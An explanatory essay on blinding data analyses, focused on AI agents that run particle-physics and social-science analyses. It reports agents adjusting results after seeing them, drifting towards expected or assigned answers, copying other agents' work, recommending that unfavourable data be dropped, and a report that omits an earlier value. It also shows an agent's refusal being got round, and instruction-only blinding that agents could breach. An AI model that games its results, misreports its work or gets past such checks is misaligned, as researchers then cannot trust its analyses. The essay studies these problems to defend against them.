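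When there is no clearly right choice, a collaboration can publish both results, as KATRIN and the Irvine group did. LIGO faced this problem with its first real detection. The wave was so loud that, when the analysts shifted the records in time to estimate the background, it matched ordinary noise in the other detector and raised the estimate. Leaving these false matches in makes the discovery look weaker than it is, but removing them means assuming that the event is real, which the analysts are trying to establish. Weinstein knows of no right answer, so he recommends calculating the background both ways to show the range.

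Labelling later work as exploratory, or "post-blind" in MacCoun's term, takes almost no extra effort and lets analysts pursue a surprise without presenting it as a prediction. The label is useful only if they then test the surprise on new data, which some experiments cannot collect.

### When the price is too high

| Safeguard | Main cost | When it is not worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden signal region | Analysts cannot examine possible signal events | The signal could be anywhere, or analysts need the signal events to check the detector |
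| Hidden offset | Some plots and comparisons have to wait | Analysts can read the answer from plots they cannot do without |
| Small open sample | Analysts may have to discard the sample | The data are very few, or conditions change too much for a sample to be typical |
| Fake events | People work on events that are not real | Outsiders must act on every event, or nobody can make convincing fakes |
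| Separate teams | Duplicated staff | The likely errors are in data that all the teams share |

A hidden offset usually takes the least work of these methods, and an experiment that measures one number needs a good reason not to use it. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blinding method works when people must inspect events one by one to classify them as signal or background. Two groups could inspect the same events separately, but they might share the same expectations.

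Separate teams do little to shrink an error bar. Suppose random scatter contributes a variance of 1 and each team's choices add 0.1. Averaging two teams' results reduces the total variance from 1.1 to 1.05, which shrinks the error bar by only about 2%, roughly what 5% more data would achieve. A second team is worth adding mainly when the analysis is complicated enough that one group could make a serious mistake without noticing.

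Strict blinding is also a poor choice for a new detector whose faults nobody yet knows. Weinstein says it can even be dangerous, because analysts may open the data and be unable to tell a signal from a malfunction. NOMAD's approach of an open first run followed by a blind one suits such an experiment better, provided the detector changes little between runs.

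## Can an AI analyst be kept blind to the answer?

Physicists can keep an AI analyst blind by storing the hidden data where the AI cannot access it. An AI analyst, or agent, is an AI system that plans and runs a data analysis itself, usually a language model with tools for writing and running code. So far, developers of agents that run whole particle-physics analyses have mostly just told them not to look at the hidden data. Agents need blinding at least as much as people do, because a language model has been trained on many of the published results and can try another version of an analysis within minutes.

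### A whole analysis from a short prompt

*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes Just Furnish Context (JFC), a system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A physicist starts it with a short prompt, such as a request to measure the properties of the Z boson, a heavy relative of the W, with archived data from ALEPH, a detector at an earlier CERN collider. Agents then plan the analysis, write the code, choose the cuts, estimate the background and the systematic errors, and draft a long report. They all run on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8. JFC consists largely of written instructions on how an analysis normally proceeds, which conventions physicists follow and how the agents should pass work to one another.

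The work goes through a series of stages, each of which ends with a written document and a review:

1. The agents survey two or three published analyses of the same kind, plan their own, and define the signal region that must stay hidden.
2. They explore the data and simulations, write the cuts and test the background estimate.
3. They run the complete fit on simulated data that contain the expected number of events. They also add an artificial signal to check that the fit finds it.
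4. They run the fit on a random 10% of the real events in the signal region, compare the outcome with the simulation and draft the report.
5. JFC stops, and a physicist approves full unblinding, asks for changes or ends the analysis.
6. After approval, the agents fit all the data and finish the report.

The physicist at the fifth stage receives the draft and a seven-point checklist. Among other things, the background model must have passed its tests, the fit must recover artificial signals, the 10% sample must show nothing strange, and the agents must have settled the reviewers' objections.

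The reviewers are also agents. One plays a senior physicist and receives only the prompt and the document, not JFC's rulebook, so that it judges the physics as an outsider would. Another checks the document row by row against the rulebook and published analyses, and a third suggests improvements. A fourth tests the plots and numbers and raises an alarm if, for example, an event count is negative or a fit does not converge. An arbiter agent combines the findings and decides whether the work passes, goes back for revision or needs a human. The arbiter may not downgrade the fourth reviewer's alarms.

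These reviews caught mistakes. In one analysis of how jets, the sprays of particles that quarks produce, split in Z decays, the agents first claimed that the data ruled out the standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of correlated errors, and the final version omits it. But the reviewers run on the same model as the agents they review, so they probably share some of the same blind spots. CMS describes a stricter practice for its own searches, in which at least two independent teams usually carry out the steps of an analysis and the wider collaboration approves it before anyone looks at the data in the signal region.

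### Results, time and price

Moreno and colleagues present six analyses, five with ALEPH data and one with CMS data. The agents' measurements include nine numbers that physicists had already published:

| Quantity | Published value | Agents' value | Difference in sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the Z boson (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.164 ± 0.040 | −0.6 |
| Width of the Z boson (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.451 ± 0.012 | −3.4 |
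| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nanobarns) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | +1.3 |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.86 ± 0.17 | −0.7 |
| Share of quark decays that give bottom quarks | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.214 ± 0.023 | −0.1 |
| Forward-backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.070 ± 0.025 | −0.9 |
| Effective weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | +0.8 |
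| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.106 ± 0.020 | −0.6 |
| Higgs signal in one decay channel | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | +0.2 |

Eight of the nine values agree with the published ones to within 2 sigma, but agreement was easy to reach because the agents' uncertainties are roughly 3 to 20 times larger. Their value for the strength of the strong force is almost 10% too low and agrees only because its uncertainty is so wide. Their Z width is plainly wrong. The agents blamed this on not fully correcting for an efficiency that changes with collision energy, but they did not fix it. Moreno and colleagues consider this typical of the agents, which often diagnosed a problem correctly and then left it.

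Nobody had published the jet measurement before for collisions of electrons and positrons, so Moreno and colleagues offer it as a candidate for others to check. It is also the only one of the six where the agents had no earlier result from such collisions to aim for.

Each analysis took about 10 hours, including pauses when the agents reached their usage limit. The agents ran on a subscription that costs about $200 a month. One subscription could in principle run about 70 analyses a month, at roughly $3 each. That figure leaves out the time physicists spend checking the results, a step Moreno and colleagues say is not safe to skip.

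### Told not to look

JFC relies on instructions to keep its agents blind, rather than restricting their access to the data. It tells them to "never access signal region data until explicitly told unblinding is approved." The prompt gives them the location of the data at the start, and the agent that runs the fits also fits the 10% sample, so it can presumably access the other 90%. The stop before full unblinding also seems to depend on an instruction, which tells the coordinating agent not to continue without a physicist's approval.

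Moreno and colleagues warn that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context, the text a model processes at one time. For example, agents kept using absolute font sizes in plots after explicit instructions not to. That mistake is harmless, but an agent could also break the order to leave the signal region alone, just by plotting all the data while looking for faults. JFC reduces this risk by starting a fresh agent for each task, with only the documents it needs. Moreno and colleagues report no breach. A physicist could look for one in the agents' logs, but an agent that overlooked the order might not log what it did.

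Human blinding also often depends on a rule, as with BABAR's filter. But a physicist who deletes such a filter knows she has broken the rule, and her colleagues may notice. Locking the data is also easier with agents. A collaboration has hundreds of members who need the same files for other work, while an agent runs in a computing environment whose contents somebody has to choose anyway. A physicist using agents could keep the signal region under an account they cannot use and copy it over after approving the analysis.

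In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat a published simulation study for a proposed collider and told them not to use the published numbers as targets. They call the work "instruction-constrained rather than formally blinded" because nothing prevented the agents from reading the numbers in the paper, which they needed to work out the method. The agents' results came within about 2% of the four published values. The researchers fixed the analysis before the formal comparison and changed nothing afterwards, which rules out adjusting the analysis in response to that comparison. However, the study cannot show what the agents would have found without access to the published values.

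*Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics*, another 2026 study with ALEPH data, reports that the researchers gave the agents the earlier ALEPH measurement at the start. As a safeguard, they relied on a physicist who had to approve each important step, including the choice of events and the way of combining systematic errors. This gives a person more chances to catch a mistake than JFC's single stop does. But the physicist also knew the earlier answer, so the approvals could not remove expectation bias.

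### The Higgs fit that moved from 0.34 to 1.20

The agents' Higgs analysis shows why the moment of unblinding matters. The agents used data that CMS recorded in 2012 to measure how often the Higgs boson decays into two tau leptons, which are short-lived, heavy relatives of the electron. They expressed the result as a signal strength, the observed rate divided by the rate that the Standard Model of particle physics predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means no Higgs signal.

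The first fit to all the data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. For one background, pairs of top quarks, it took the number of events from a simulation and let that number vary by an arbitrary 35% either way. The agents had also measured this background directly, using events with a jet from a bottom quark. Top quarks usually produce such jets, and the signal selection rejects events that contain them. The agents found only about 65% as many top-quark events as the simulation predicted, but they left this measurement out of the first fit. When they added it, the result changed to 1.20 ± 1.13.

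There is a good case that this correction was sound. A measurement is better than an arbitrary allowance, and a referee would probably have asked for the change. The agents measured the background using events outside the signal region, so the figure of 65% does not come from the Higgs result. They had already made this measurement, so they were completing their analysis rather than inventing a new method. They also made a correction that made their fit look much worse. A faulty test had shown almost perfect agreement between the fit and the data, with a probability of about 0.99, and the agents replaced it with the standard test, which gave 0.065.

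But blinding is meant to prevent this kind of decision. The agents changed the background after seeing a low result, and the change brought the result close to the value that theory predicts. The first result was only about half a sigma below 1, so it gave no statistical reason to look for a mistake. Omitting the measurement was an error whatever the result, but the agents might never have noticed it if the first fit had given 1.1.

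The agents moved the result by 0.86 when they changed one assumption. That is almost four times the uncertainty from random scatter, which is 0.23, but less than the 1.10 from systematic errors. The fit contains about twenty systematic uncertainties, and analysts who kept revising them could probably reach 1 through a series of defensible changes and then stop.

The change was probably right, but because the agents knew the result when they made it, the agreement between 1.20 and 1 is no longer evidence that the rest of the analysis is correct. Moreno and colleagues give both values in their main text and say that a human reviewer should check how much the result depends on this background. In their letter about the measurement, which appears in an appendix, the agents report that 1.20 "lands directly on" the published CMS result and do not mention the earlier value.

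The 10% sample was poor protection here. With a tenth of the data, the random scatter would be about 0.73 (0.23 times the square root of 10), still smaller than the systematic error. So the sample would have given the agents, and the physicist who approved the unblinding, a rough view of the final answer.

JFC's review is also weaker after unblinding than before. Five reviewers and the arbiter examine the fits to simulated data and to the 10% sample, but only two reviewers examine the fit to the full data before the agents start on the final report. The physicists' comments also mostly come after unblinding, when everyone has seen the answer.

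Each JFC agent starts without memory of earlier work, so a physicist could ask a new agent whether the fit should use the arbitrary allowance or the measurement, without telling it the result. A human collaboration cannot easily do this. Physicists could also restart the agents from the moment of unblinding, replace the first result with 1.1 or 2.5, and count how often the agents went back to the top-quark background. If they did so mainly after low results, expectation would be a large part of the explanation.

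### Knowing the expected value and knowing one's own

A language model trained on the literature will have learned that the Higgs signal strength should be 1. The JFC agents could also look up what CMS had measured, because their prompt named the CMS papers. No instruction can remove this knowledge, but physicists also know what result to expect, as the Muon g-2 analysts did.

Expectation bias requires an analyst to know both the expected answer and her own current result. If she knows that the answer should be 1, she still cannot steer towards it without knowing whether her result is above or below 1. A hidden offset conceals her current result, so it works on an AI model that already knows the expected answer for the same reason that it works on a physicist who does.

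Suppose an outsider had secretly mixed simulated Higgs events into the CMS data, enough to raise the signal strength by some unknown amount between 0 and 10. If that amount had been 3.8, the agents' first fit would have given about 4.1, and the new background treatment would have raised it to about 5.0. Like the KTeV analysts, the agents would have seen only the size of the change and would have had to decide on the merits whether to use the measured background.

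To keep AI agents blind, an outsider has to alter the data before the agents receive them. KTeV and the Muon g-2 teams put offsets in their own software and trusted themselves not to look. An agent reads and writes the software, so it could find such an offset or run the fit without it. Muon g-2's secret clock is a better model because it altered the data themselves.

Open data weaken this protection because an agent with internet access can download the unaltered version. CERN's public archive, CERN Open Data, includes an example analysis of the same Higgs decay, with public code and plots of the CMS data against the expected background. Moreno and colleagues have since published the complete statistical model of their own Higgs fit and the number of events in the signal region, 27,240. An agent given an altered copy of the data could compare it with these numbers to estimate how many events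 someone had added. Cutting off internet access would prevent the downloads, but the published numbers may be in the training data of later models.

Agents that know the expected value do not always drift towards it. The agents left the width of the Z boson 3.4 sigma from the published figure. When Moreno and colleagues ran the Higgs prompt once with another model, Claude Fable 5, the best fit was negative. These cases are too few to show how often agents do drift towards known answers.

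Researchers can also hide names that would prompt a model to draw on what it already knows. OpenTrain AI summarises a study that tested this on models ranking possible targets for cancer drugs. Blinding changed 16% of the top 20 predictions, but the models found just as many already validated targets. The study's claim is that without blinding nobody can tell how closely a model is following the intended procedure, not that the blinded rankings are better. Blinding a model this way would be difficult in particle physics, because it could recognise the Higgs boson from its mass and decays even without its name.

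### Sealed answers

A benchmark can go further than a real experiment because its designers choose the true answers. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes most of JFC's developers, gave agents simulated CMS data and four tasks, such as measuring the Higgs boson's mass. Each agent had up to seven and a half hours, internet access and one practice dataset. The researchers then froze the agent's program and ran it offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets. These had different true values and slightly different simulated detectors, and some contained no signal.

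Remembering that the Higgs mass is 125 GeV does not help an agent when the true mass in a sealed dataset is 115 GeV. The number of background events also varies randomly by more than the number of signal events, so an agent cannot infer the signal from the size of the file. Because AI agents under test have sometimes tried to find out how they are scored, Novák and colleagues also check each session's records for access to the hidden answers.

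For each dataset, they calculate a penalty:

ln(*σ*/*σ*ₑ) + (*z*² − 1)/2

Here *σ* is the agent's stated uncertainty, *σ*ₑ is that of an expert analysis of the same data, and *z* is the agent's error divided by *σ*. An agent that is as accurate and as honest about its uncertainty as the expert has an average penalty of zero. Understating the uncertainty lowers the score on average. If the agent claims half the expert's uncertainty but makes errors of the same size, the first term is −0.69, but *z*² averages 4, so the second term is +1.5. The total penalty is about 0.8, which cuts the final score to about a fifth of the expert's.

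The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, reached 60% of the expert score on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 31%. A score of 50% means roughly that the agent did as well as the expert would have with half the data. In six sessions on one calibration task, Gemini 4 Argon beat the expert. The most common fault across the models was underestimating the uncertainty, which is hard to detect in a real measurement because nobody knows the true answer.

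Physicists could treat real data in the same way. Agents would develop the analysis on simulations, then hand over a frozen program for someone else to run once on the real data. This is the strictest form of blinding, but it would prevent the agents from noticing faults that appear only in the real data, such as the drifting voltage at KATRIN or the plane that LIGO recorded.

### Do AI analysts look for the result they want?

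A preferred result can bias an AI's analysis even when nobody asks for that result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) used one short paragraph to give each agent a belief, and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agents worked on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Each question had 20 agents for each of two opposing beliefs, 160 in all.

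On all four questions, the agents' reported results leaned towards their assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views who had analysed the same survey data. The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship from the data. The gap shrank to less than half its original size but did not disappear, so the agents were finding opposite effects in noise.

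The gap seems to have come from how the agents responded to their results. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they saw more results, and again when they chose which model to report. In one case, two agents saw essentially the same negative effect of immigration. One accepted it as evidence, while the other, whose assigned belief was favourable to immigration, blamed hidden differences between countries and proposed a new model. Human analysts often treat unwelcome results the same way.

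Review of the final reports did not solve the problem. Of the 160 analyses, 137 passed a review by another company's AI model. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of them, and in 31 of those, most reviewers found no major error. Each analysis was defensible on its own, and the bias came from which one the agent chose. JFC's reviewers see more than a final report, but they could easily miss this kind of bias if the agents did not record the alternatives they rejected.

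Blinding might work well here, since the agents began to diverge only after they had seen results. A program could return each estimate with a hidden sign and offset, so that an agent would learn whether its model ran properly but not whether the result suited its belief. Miao and colleagues did not test this. Blinding might not remove all the bias, because the agents also preferred different ways of measuring immigration, and an agent that knew from the literature which measure gives which answer could choose the one that suited its belief without seeing any results.

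In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers openly told two agents to choose the defensible analysis closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, increases that could be due to chance. Yet the first agent's written verdict on the hypothesis flipped. A collaboration that checked only the numbers would have missed this, and blinding the numbers would not have prevented it, because the bias entered when the agent put the result into words.

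Other experiments show how unpredictable agents are. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to pick out favourable results in one setting but picked them out in up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes a method called selective replay to detect this selection and correct the statistics for it. Miao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which explicit prompting made agents inflate their estimates but a hint about the desired direction had only a modest effect.

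This behaviour also appears when people use agents at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company's A/B tests, which compare how users respond to two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping data from days that had gone badly. Users may also get round an agent's refusal by asking for valid reasons to exclude a particular date. The company now audits finished sessions for exclusions that someone added after seeing the results.

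### A thousand tries for seventeen dollars

Speed makes all these problems worse because an AI can try many more analyses. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, an agent fitted 100 models in about 15 minutes for $1.68, so a thousand models would cost about $17. A human analyst might need months to try that many.

Each extra try raises both the chance of a false alarm and the expected size of the largest one. The largest of ten independent results from pure noise averages about 1.5 sigma, the largest of a hundred 2.5, of a thousand 3.2, and of a million 4.9. An analyst who makes a thousand independent tries and keeps the best will therefore usually have a 3-sigma hint of something that does not exist. Versions of one analysis share most of their events and are not independent, so the real figures are lower. Even so, the particle physicists' 5-sigma rule gives less protection against an AI agent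 than against a graduate student, because the agent can try many more analyses.

A small open sample also needs stricter handling when the analysts are AI agents. If agents try a thousand independent cuts on 10% of the data and keep the one with the largest excess, they can get a false excess of 3.2 sigma, which is still about 1 sigma after they add the other 90%. Klein and Roodman saw little need to discard a sample that small, but they had human analysts in mind. JFC's final fit includes the 10%, and leaving it out would be safer.

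Repeated checks against hidden data also make it a weaker safeguard. Suppose an agent tunes its cuts on one half of the data and tests them on the other half, the holdout. The first test is fair, but if the agent keeps changing the cuts after poor results and testing again, it gradually tunes them to the holdout too.

In 2015 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to limit this, called the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the hidden half and can only send questions to a program that guards it. For each question, the program calculates the answer on both halves:

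- If the two answers roughly agree, the program returns the answer from the open half, which the analyst already had. She learns almost nothing about the hidden data except that her result holds up there.
- If they disagree, the program returns the answer from the hidden half with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program adds random noise to the comparison so that the analyst can't learn the exact limit of agreement. Suppose an agent has found a 3.2-sigma excess in the open half after a thousand tries. If the excess is only noise, the hidden half will probably show something near zero, and the program will return a noisy value such as 0.4. The agent learns that the excess was false but gets too little detail to tune its next cut to the hidden events. Since only disagreements use up the budget, an analyst who mostly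 avoids tuning to noise can ask a great many questions.

The reusable holdout protects against tuning to random fluctuations, but not against tuning toward a desired answer. Both halves have the same calibration and background model, so if an agent adjusted the top-quark background to bring the Higgs result to 1, it would get the same answer from each half and the guard program would not flag a discrepancy. The collaboration would still need a hidden offset to prevent this. The guard program must also be the only way to access the hidden half, which is impossible if the data are already public.

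Researchers can avoid this problem by committing to a method before the test material exists. The Higgs physicists did so in 2012 by fixing their selection before they looked at new data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to studies that use a language model to label or generate their data. A written plan does little for such studies if the model already exists, because a researcher can try many prompts, find one that gives a significant result, and then register it as if she had chosen it in advance. If she registers the plan for a model that no company has released yet, she cannot have tested prompts on it.

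## Can many AI analysts replace independent teams?

Many AI analysts can show quickly and cheaply how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, but they are probably a weaker check on mistakes than the same number of human teams. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Because these analyses are cheap, a researcher can also run hundreds of them and publish only the one she likes.

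### Five thousand analyses of three datasets

Organisers of human many-analyst studies need months or years to coordinate dozens of teams. Bertran and colleagues used about 5,000 runs of AI analysts instead. In each run, a language model had up to an hour to clean a dataset, choose a statistical method, estimate a quantity the researchers had fixed in advance, and state whether the data supported a hypothesis. The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The datasets were the football red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programmers take to complete a task, and American election surveys that record people's television habits and political views.

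Another AI model read the complete record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong target quantity or no measure of uncertainty. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed, but their results still varied widely, and the estimates from the election surveys ranged from negative to positive. Bertran and colleagues conclude that AI analysts reproduce the kind of spread found among human teams.

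They could also shift the answers by changing the persona, a few lines in the prompt that described the analyst's attitude. The five personas ranged from one that called the hypothesis implausible to one that openly encouraged the agent to search for a supportive result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these two personas by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and by 66 on the programming trial. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made little difference on its own. Miao and colleagues did find a clear effect from belief alone, perhaps because their agents went through ten rounds of models and saw the results of each.

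The AI auditor narrowed these gaps but did not close them. It rejected 57% of the runs with the most aggressive persona and 21% of those with the most sceptical one. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs and between 26% and 48% of the runs by each of the other models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, or it may have overlooked mistakes that it would have made itself, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations.

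### What agents choose when nobody tells them

Even when the dataset, hypothesis and target quantity are fixed, an analyst still has many decisions to make. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined 204 of the football analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the scripts of 19 human teams from the original study. They used a language model to help extract 3,946 decisions from the code and group them into 317 questions, such as how to treat players with no skin-tone rating.

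Most of these questions came up in only a few analyses. The analysts disagreed on just 17 of the questions that came up in at least a quarter of the analyses. Of these, the one that most affected the agents' verdicts was how to calculate the uncertainty of the estimate, which had also caused trouble for some of the human teams.

Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the agents' decisions from their final reports, compared with 53% for human teams. When Bertran and colleagues tried to sort the agents' decisions into a list of expected categories, a third didn't fit any of them.

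Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used the same football data to compare human analysts with 100 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The agent rated its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and three data scientists rated the 29 original human reports on the same scale. About 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent runs scored above 50. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, but the agent scores fell into two clusters, near 70 and near 40.

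The larger majority among the agents is therefore not stronger evidence of bias among referees. If most runs analyse the data in one of two ways, a hundred runs mainly show how often the model chooses each. Rewolinski and colleagues also varied the agents' prompts by renaming columns, adding irrelevant ones or suggesting an answer, but they found that the type of change made little difference to the scores.

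Clusters also appeared when researchers repeated the same instructions. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to work out how often departments reappointed people and relate that rate to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt format and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words) ten times, for 480 runs in total. Even at temperature zero, where a model should choose the most likely word each time, identical runs sometimes gave different estimates.

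Cui and Alexander traced the differences mainly to data preparation, such as how the code sorted records and handled missing names. Most runs found no significant relationship, as did a human analyst, but a few would have led to the opposite conclusion. The study covered only one task, and unlike newer agents, the models could not revise their code after seeing an error.

### Alone, after review, and after seeing the best reports

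Gao and Xiao tested whether AI analysts would converge if they could learn from one another. They gave 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6, about 7 billion rows of trading records covering ten years of a fund that tracks the American stock market. Each agent tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, such as whether trading volume had grown, and reported an average change per year. Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents because in trial runs some had found and copied other agents' work.

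The agents worked alone at first. The middle half of their estimates covered a range of only 0.43 percentage points a year for one hypothesis but 10.69 for trading volume. Nearly all the disagreement about volume came from whether agents measured it in dollars or in shares. Those that used dollars found that volume grew by 6.1% a year, while those that used shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be true, because the fund's price rose over the decade.

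Next, AI reviewers commented on each report and the agents revised their work. The spread of estimates hardly changed for any hypothesis, although 42% of the agents switched to a different measure. Across all six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle value and 36% moved away from it.

Finally, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to copying. For market efficiency, the top reports used the variance ratio, and 71% of the agents that had used a rival measure switched to it. For volume, 87% of the agents that had measured dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. These opposite switches would be odd if the agents had been weighing the merits of the two measures.

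Nobody can tell whether the estimates moved towards the truth, because these hypotheses have no known correct answers and some have more than one sensible answer. The switching suggests that the agents moved only towards agreement. Gao and Xiao used simple prompts and one round of review, so a better-designed process might achieve more than agreement. But a collaboration that wants the spread among AI analysts to be informative should not let them see each other's reports until all of them have finished, as the Event Horizon Telescope did with its imaging teams.

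Gao and Xiao's experiment cost $1,558, or roughly $10 per agent for all three stages, and took about 25 hours. The human finance study they modelled it on took 27 person-years.

### What copies of one model share

Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers its developer fixed in training. Copies differ only in their random word choices and in their prompts, tools or data. If the model's training didn't cover the fact that some method fails on small samples, every copy will have the same gap. Human teams with similar training also share gaps, but their members have read different books and worked on different data.

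Gao and Xiao's agents had clear habits of this kind. All 150 fitted a trend line to the data, and none calculated relative changes, which 58% of the human teams in the earlier study had done. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged trend lines. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents chose one family of measures and every Opus agent chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 counted shares to measure volume, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

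A narrow spread among copies can therefore be misleading. The middle half of the Codex agents' estimates for volume spanned 1.7 percentage points a year, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who saw only the Codex results would think the question was nearly settled, but the agents agreed mostly because they shared a habit.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from several developers should help, since they have different weights. But developers train on much of the same text, and their models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42%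 and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

Other researchers have measured the correlation between models' errors, the quantity *r* from the earlier section on independent teams. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied AI judges that picked the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The last column of the table uses the formula for correlated errors, 2/(1 + *r*), to show how many independent analysts two correlated ones are worth.

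| Who is compared | Task | Error correlation | Two are worth this many independent analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers from one small model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Two different small models | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, in pairs | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Two leading models from different developers | Judging answers | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| A leading model and an open-weight model | Judging answers | 0.07 | 1.87 |
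| Two human forecasters | Forecasts | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.5 to 1.8 |

Adding more models with the same correlation hardly helps. Thirty answers from thirty different small models are worth only about 1.65 independent ones.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Very accurate models get the easy questions right, so most of their errors are on questions that are difficult or have a faulty answer key. In the small-model study, removing questions with suspicious answer keys changed the average error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause.

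The correlations also vary widely between studies. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far leading models deviated on 62 tasks. Most of them deviated on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. In the forecasting study, models from the same two developers had a correlation of 0.74. How independent two models are evidently depends on the task and the model versions, so a collaboration can't assume that a figure from someone else's benchmark applies to its own analysis.

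None of these studies measured errors in a complete data analysis. That would require data with a known true answer, such as the sealed physics datasets of HEP-Ex-Bench. The studies' numbers are good evidence that models share errors, but only a rough guide to how many two AI analysts would share.

### What mixing developers can achieve

Researchers often combine several models by taking the majority answer, which works badly if the models share misconceptions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

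Agreement among models is more useful on questions that they rarely get wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. Two of those six answers were actually correct but had been graded as wrong. In the other four, all the models made the same omission or followed the same convention, so asking them again would not have exposed the problem.

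A collaboration choosing AI analysts should therefore look for models that make different errors, whichever company made them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest one way to find them. They applied file compression to text from pairs of models, because texts with similar patterns compress better together. Among 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure shared about half as many wrong answers beyond chance as the pairs that differed least. Similarity in the meaning of the models' answers didn't predict shared errors. The relationship between compression and shared errors is weak, and even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would explain.

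Less capable models often make more errors, but ones that are more independent. Suppose each leading model's error has a variance of 1. Averaging the estimates of two leading models whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 gives an error variance of 0.71. Replacing one of them with a weaker model, whose error has a variance of 2 and a correlation of 0.07 with the leading model's, gives 0.80. The weaker model is less useful for averaging here, but it is better for finding the leading model's mistakes because it is less likely to repeat them.

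The same reasoning applies to AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a grader accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. A model from another developer should be a somewhat better reviewer, and a human who checks a sample of the work can catch errors that all the models make.

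### Publishing the analysis one likes

A human team that spends two months on an analysis has little choice but to publish it, whereas a researcher with a hundred AI analyses can choose which one her readers see. In Gao and Xiao's data, she could have shown that trading volume rose by 6% a year or fell by almost 5%, using a standard measure in either case. She would not need to write a misleading prompt or reject a valid run.

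Rewolinski and colleagues found that at least one run of their agent answered yes on each of 11 datasets, but on 6 of them the full set of runs did not support a yes. Asking the agent how sure it was did not help much, because its estimate of how often a repeat would give a more positive answer had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual frequency, and only 0.18 when the data contained no real relationship.

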